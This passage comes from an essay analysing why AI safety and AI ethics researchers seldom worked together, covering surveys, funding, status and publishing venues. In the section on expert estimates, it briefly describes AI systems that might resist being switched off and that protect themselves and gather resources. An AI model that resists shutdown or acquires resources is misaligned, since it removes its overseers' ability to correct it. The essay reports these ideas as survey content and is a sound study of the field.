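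The bridging papers concentrated on a few subjects. About 31 per cent of them dealt with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of disengaged papers did. Both groups had wanted similar rules on auditing in 2023, but public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reports, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety and only one of the 21 from ethics.

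Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also describes safety research as having widened, in response to criticism, to include governance and the study of whole systems. The safety field may therefore have absorbed some of the ethics field's subjects without working with ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest another possible explanation, that researchers sound more alike because they now use the same AI tools to write their papers.

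### Different estimates of the danger

The simplest explanation for the divide, given in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, is that the two groups disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance is near zero has little reason to work on the problem, even briefly.

The best available survey supports part of this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Average agreement that people could always switch off a misbehaving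 system was 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.93 among academics and 2.71 among people in industry.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to protect itself and gather resources. Field concluded that clearer teaching would help. It might, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject.

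The survey is weak evidence about the 2023 dispute. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, no more than about ten of those who replied were safety researchers, and there was no separate category for people who study present harms. The survey shows that technical experts' priorities correlate with their beliefs about control, but it can't show that the same beliefs kept Bender or Gebru from joining the calls.

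The main argument against this explanation is that people don't need to agree on a probability to work together. In Field's sample, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. Stix and Maas had designed their bargains for people who disagreed in this way. Different estimates explain why the groups chose different problems, but not why the groups so rarely cooperated on audits or liability, which both wanted.

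If the explanation is right, cooperation should grow as AI becomes more capable and sceptics revise their estimates. Consumer groups endorsed a warning about catastrophe in September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, which fits that prediction. Both measurements end in 2025, too early to show whether cooperation among researchers has grown as well.

### Insults, status and the press

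Researchers also had personal reasons to stay away from joint work. Present-harm researchers remembered years of being dismissed, and Bristow and Thorburn quote someone on the other side describing a taboo under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person". Because the topic was so sensitive, Bristow and Thorburn withheld some of their references and thanked the people who had commented on their essay without naming them. If people did not want their names on an essay about reconciliation, they probably expected that being seen to favour it would hurt them.

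This is suggestive, but nobody seems to have asked a good sample of researchers whether an insult made them turn down a joint project. Open hostility is also rare in formal papers, appearing in 32 out of more than 3,500. Much of the abuse took place on social media, which neither measurement covered. Distrust may also be partly an effect of the disagreement. A researcher who thinks her opponents are spreading a false alarm on behalf of rich companies would not change her mind if they were more polite.

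Steven Byrnes, who is very worried about extinction, suggested in 2023 that the argument was really about status. He thought the distraction claim made little sense taken literally. Nobody complains that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people usually campaign against both. In AI, the leading campaigners on the two issues were rivals. In his view, anyone who backed measures against extinction would implicitly be admitting that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right and Timnit Gebru wrong, which would make everything else Yudkowsky's side believed seem more credible.

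One reader gave a good reply, imagining a police reformer who wakes up to find the newspapers full of warnings that demons have possessed the police. She would call this a distraction because she thinks it is absurd, regardless of how it affects anyone's status. Byrnes answered that people often tolerate allies with strange beliefs. A climate scientist may think it is nonsense to call the Earth a living being but still speak kindly of environmentalists who do. He would have expected critics of AI companies to speak similarly of people who feared extinction, and to welcome the extra suspicion of the industry, but many were much harsher.

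Byrnes's answer shows that people can disbelieve a claim without feeling contempt for those who make it, but the critics had another reason for contempt. They thought fear of extinction served the companies, so they did not see the people spreading it as odd allies. The status explanation is still a guess by a member of one group about the other group's motives. It would apply equally to catastrophic-risk researchers who gloated over their press coverage.

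Bristow and Thorburn also blamed the media. They thought it had overstated the conflict, though they offered no count of articles, and pointed out that frightening stories about extinction attract readers. But the press published several of the calls for reconciliation, and journalists did not decide which researchers wrote conference papers together. Coverage may have made the quarrel worse, but it is the least convincing explanation for why the fields engaged so little with each other.

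### Unequal money

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a *Politico* article from October 2023, described how Open Philanthropy had built up influence on AI policy. The foundation got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had close ties to effective altruism. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute, which placed people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, $15.5 million that year to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biosecurity, and $97 million since 2019 to CSET at Georgetown. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several more well-funded groups had appeared, most of them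 linked to effective altruism.

Deborah Raji, a leading advocate of independent audits, told *Politico* that present-harm groups were outmatched. She called the catastrophic-risk side "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would take up AI only once and would address the wrong problem.

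Their suspicion affected the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a proposal the groups might have shared. One of Blumenthal's staff was a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and Raji feared that people funded by Open Philanthropy would help large companies by pushing for licences. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Even a researcher who liked the framework's provisions on liability and human review had some reason to wonder whom it would benefit.

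Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it supported many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden rich developers most. Horizon's director said it neither screened fellows for their beliefs nor assigned them to particular offices. *Politico* found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued a range of opinions. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as one of covert influence, but some of the details came from Horizon's own website.

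Nobody has shown how unequal the funding was overall. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which is Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on "navigating transformative AI". In 2023, ten funders promised a similar amount, $200 million, for work on present harms. The two sums are hard to compare because the first is one funder's spending and the second is a joint promise, and neither includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. It is also unclear which side some grants helped. For example, CSET's advice on incident reporting covered both kinds of harm.

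Unequal funding explains why the two groups of researchers resent each other better than it explains why they work separately. In principle, the inequality could have made joint projects easier, since a rich funder could pay for them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that financial interests contribute to the divide but do not fully explain it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding and lobbying may be among the main causes of confrontation, but they did not study either.

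### Separate training, venues and manners

The two groups trained in different places. Present-harm researchers usually publish at academic conferences, while much catastrophic-risk research appears first on laboratories' websites or on forums such as LessWrong. The AI publication Transformer found that catastrophic-risk researchers had partly chosen to publish this way. Those who expect superhuman AI within a few years do not want to wait months for peer review, and universities had long treated catastrophic risk as a fringe subject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

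Outsiders can find it hard to enter the AI safety field. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must earn existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Many researchers also live near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and share friends and sometimes partners. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers from the safety field reinvent existing methods. These academics have no stake in the quarrel over extinction, so their complaint suggests that the field is also isolated from researchers outside that quarrel.

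In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published the most detailed study of how this community works. They examined its research papers and the channels Ahmed had described at Stanford, from web forums to prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. A student can find the ideas in a reading group, get career advice from people who share them, take a job at an AI company and follow new research on the community's forums, without needing to read the other field's work.

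*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and her colleagues found close networks, a shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These habits save time among people who know one another, but they also make it easy to ignore criticism from a sociologist they don't know, whether or not it is right.

Ahmed's team studied only one side, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly any equivalent research exists on the ethics field. That field may be just as closed. A stronger objection is that the barrier may have little to do with AI risk. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes friction between computational and social research in general, including disputes inside AI ethics, where quantitative work gains acceptance more easily than work based on people's experience. Computer scientists and sociologists might struggle to write papers together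 even if they agreed about the risk of extinction. The bridging papers fit this account, since most dealt with values and governance and very few with engineering.

Separate institutions cannot fully explain why the calls gained so little ground either. Campaigners on military AI came from both groups and worked together for years. Researchers may also have built separate venues partly because they already disagreed.

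### Who was supposed to act?

The calls may have gained little ground partly because few of them came from established present-harm researchers. Bridging research also includes nearly twice as many papers from safety as from ethics. Present-harm researchers who already felt outmatched could have seen an invitation written mostly by the better-organised group as an offer to join on that group's terms, even though Lazar and Nelson had asked for nearly the opposite.

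Most of the calls also did not say who in particular should do the work. Bristow and Thorburn addressed everyone who works on AI, and Price and Connelly asked people to care about both kinds of risk. A young researcher who took this advice would still have needed a grant, a willing co-author from the other field and a conference whose reviewers understood both. Roytburg and Miller have since proposed workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Their proposal is more practical because the association that published their paper could organise such workshops.

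Campaigns with an organiser, a text and a deadline did better than the 2023 calls. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, people from both groups signed letters within weeks. But opposing a bill is easier than building a research programme, so the comparison favours the campaigns.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested parts of two explanations and hardly examined the others. None of their studies compares people who accepted an invitation to work together with people who refused one.

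| Explanation | Evidence so far | A study that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Different estimates of losing control | Partly tested, in a small survey without present-harm researchers | Ask both groups for their estimates, then see who joins joint projects |
| Distrust after insults | Conjecture, supported by anecdotes | Interview researchers who declined to cooperate |
| Unequal money | Many grants documented, effect on cooperation untested | Offer joint grants and see who applies |
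| Separate training and venues | Separation measured, its causes untested | Compare co-authorship before and after joint conferences |
| Status | Conjecture | Vary who appears to have written the same proposal |
| Press interest in conflict | Conjecture | Count articles on the quarrel and on joint work |
| One-sided or vague calls | The imbalance is countable, its effect untested | Compare replies to general appeals and to specific requests |

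Separate training and venues best explain why most researchers said nothing about the other field, since people don't discuss work they never come across, even if they have nothing against it. This explanation fits Bender and Gebru much less well, because they knew the other side's arguments and rejected them. Disbelief in the danger and distrust of the industry seem more important in their case, and the two were hard to separate because each made the other look more reasonable. A joint conference might get more researchers to discuss the other field, but it would probably do little to persuade critics like Bender and Gebru without evidence about the danger that both sides accepted or funding that neither side distrusted.
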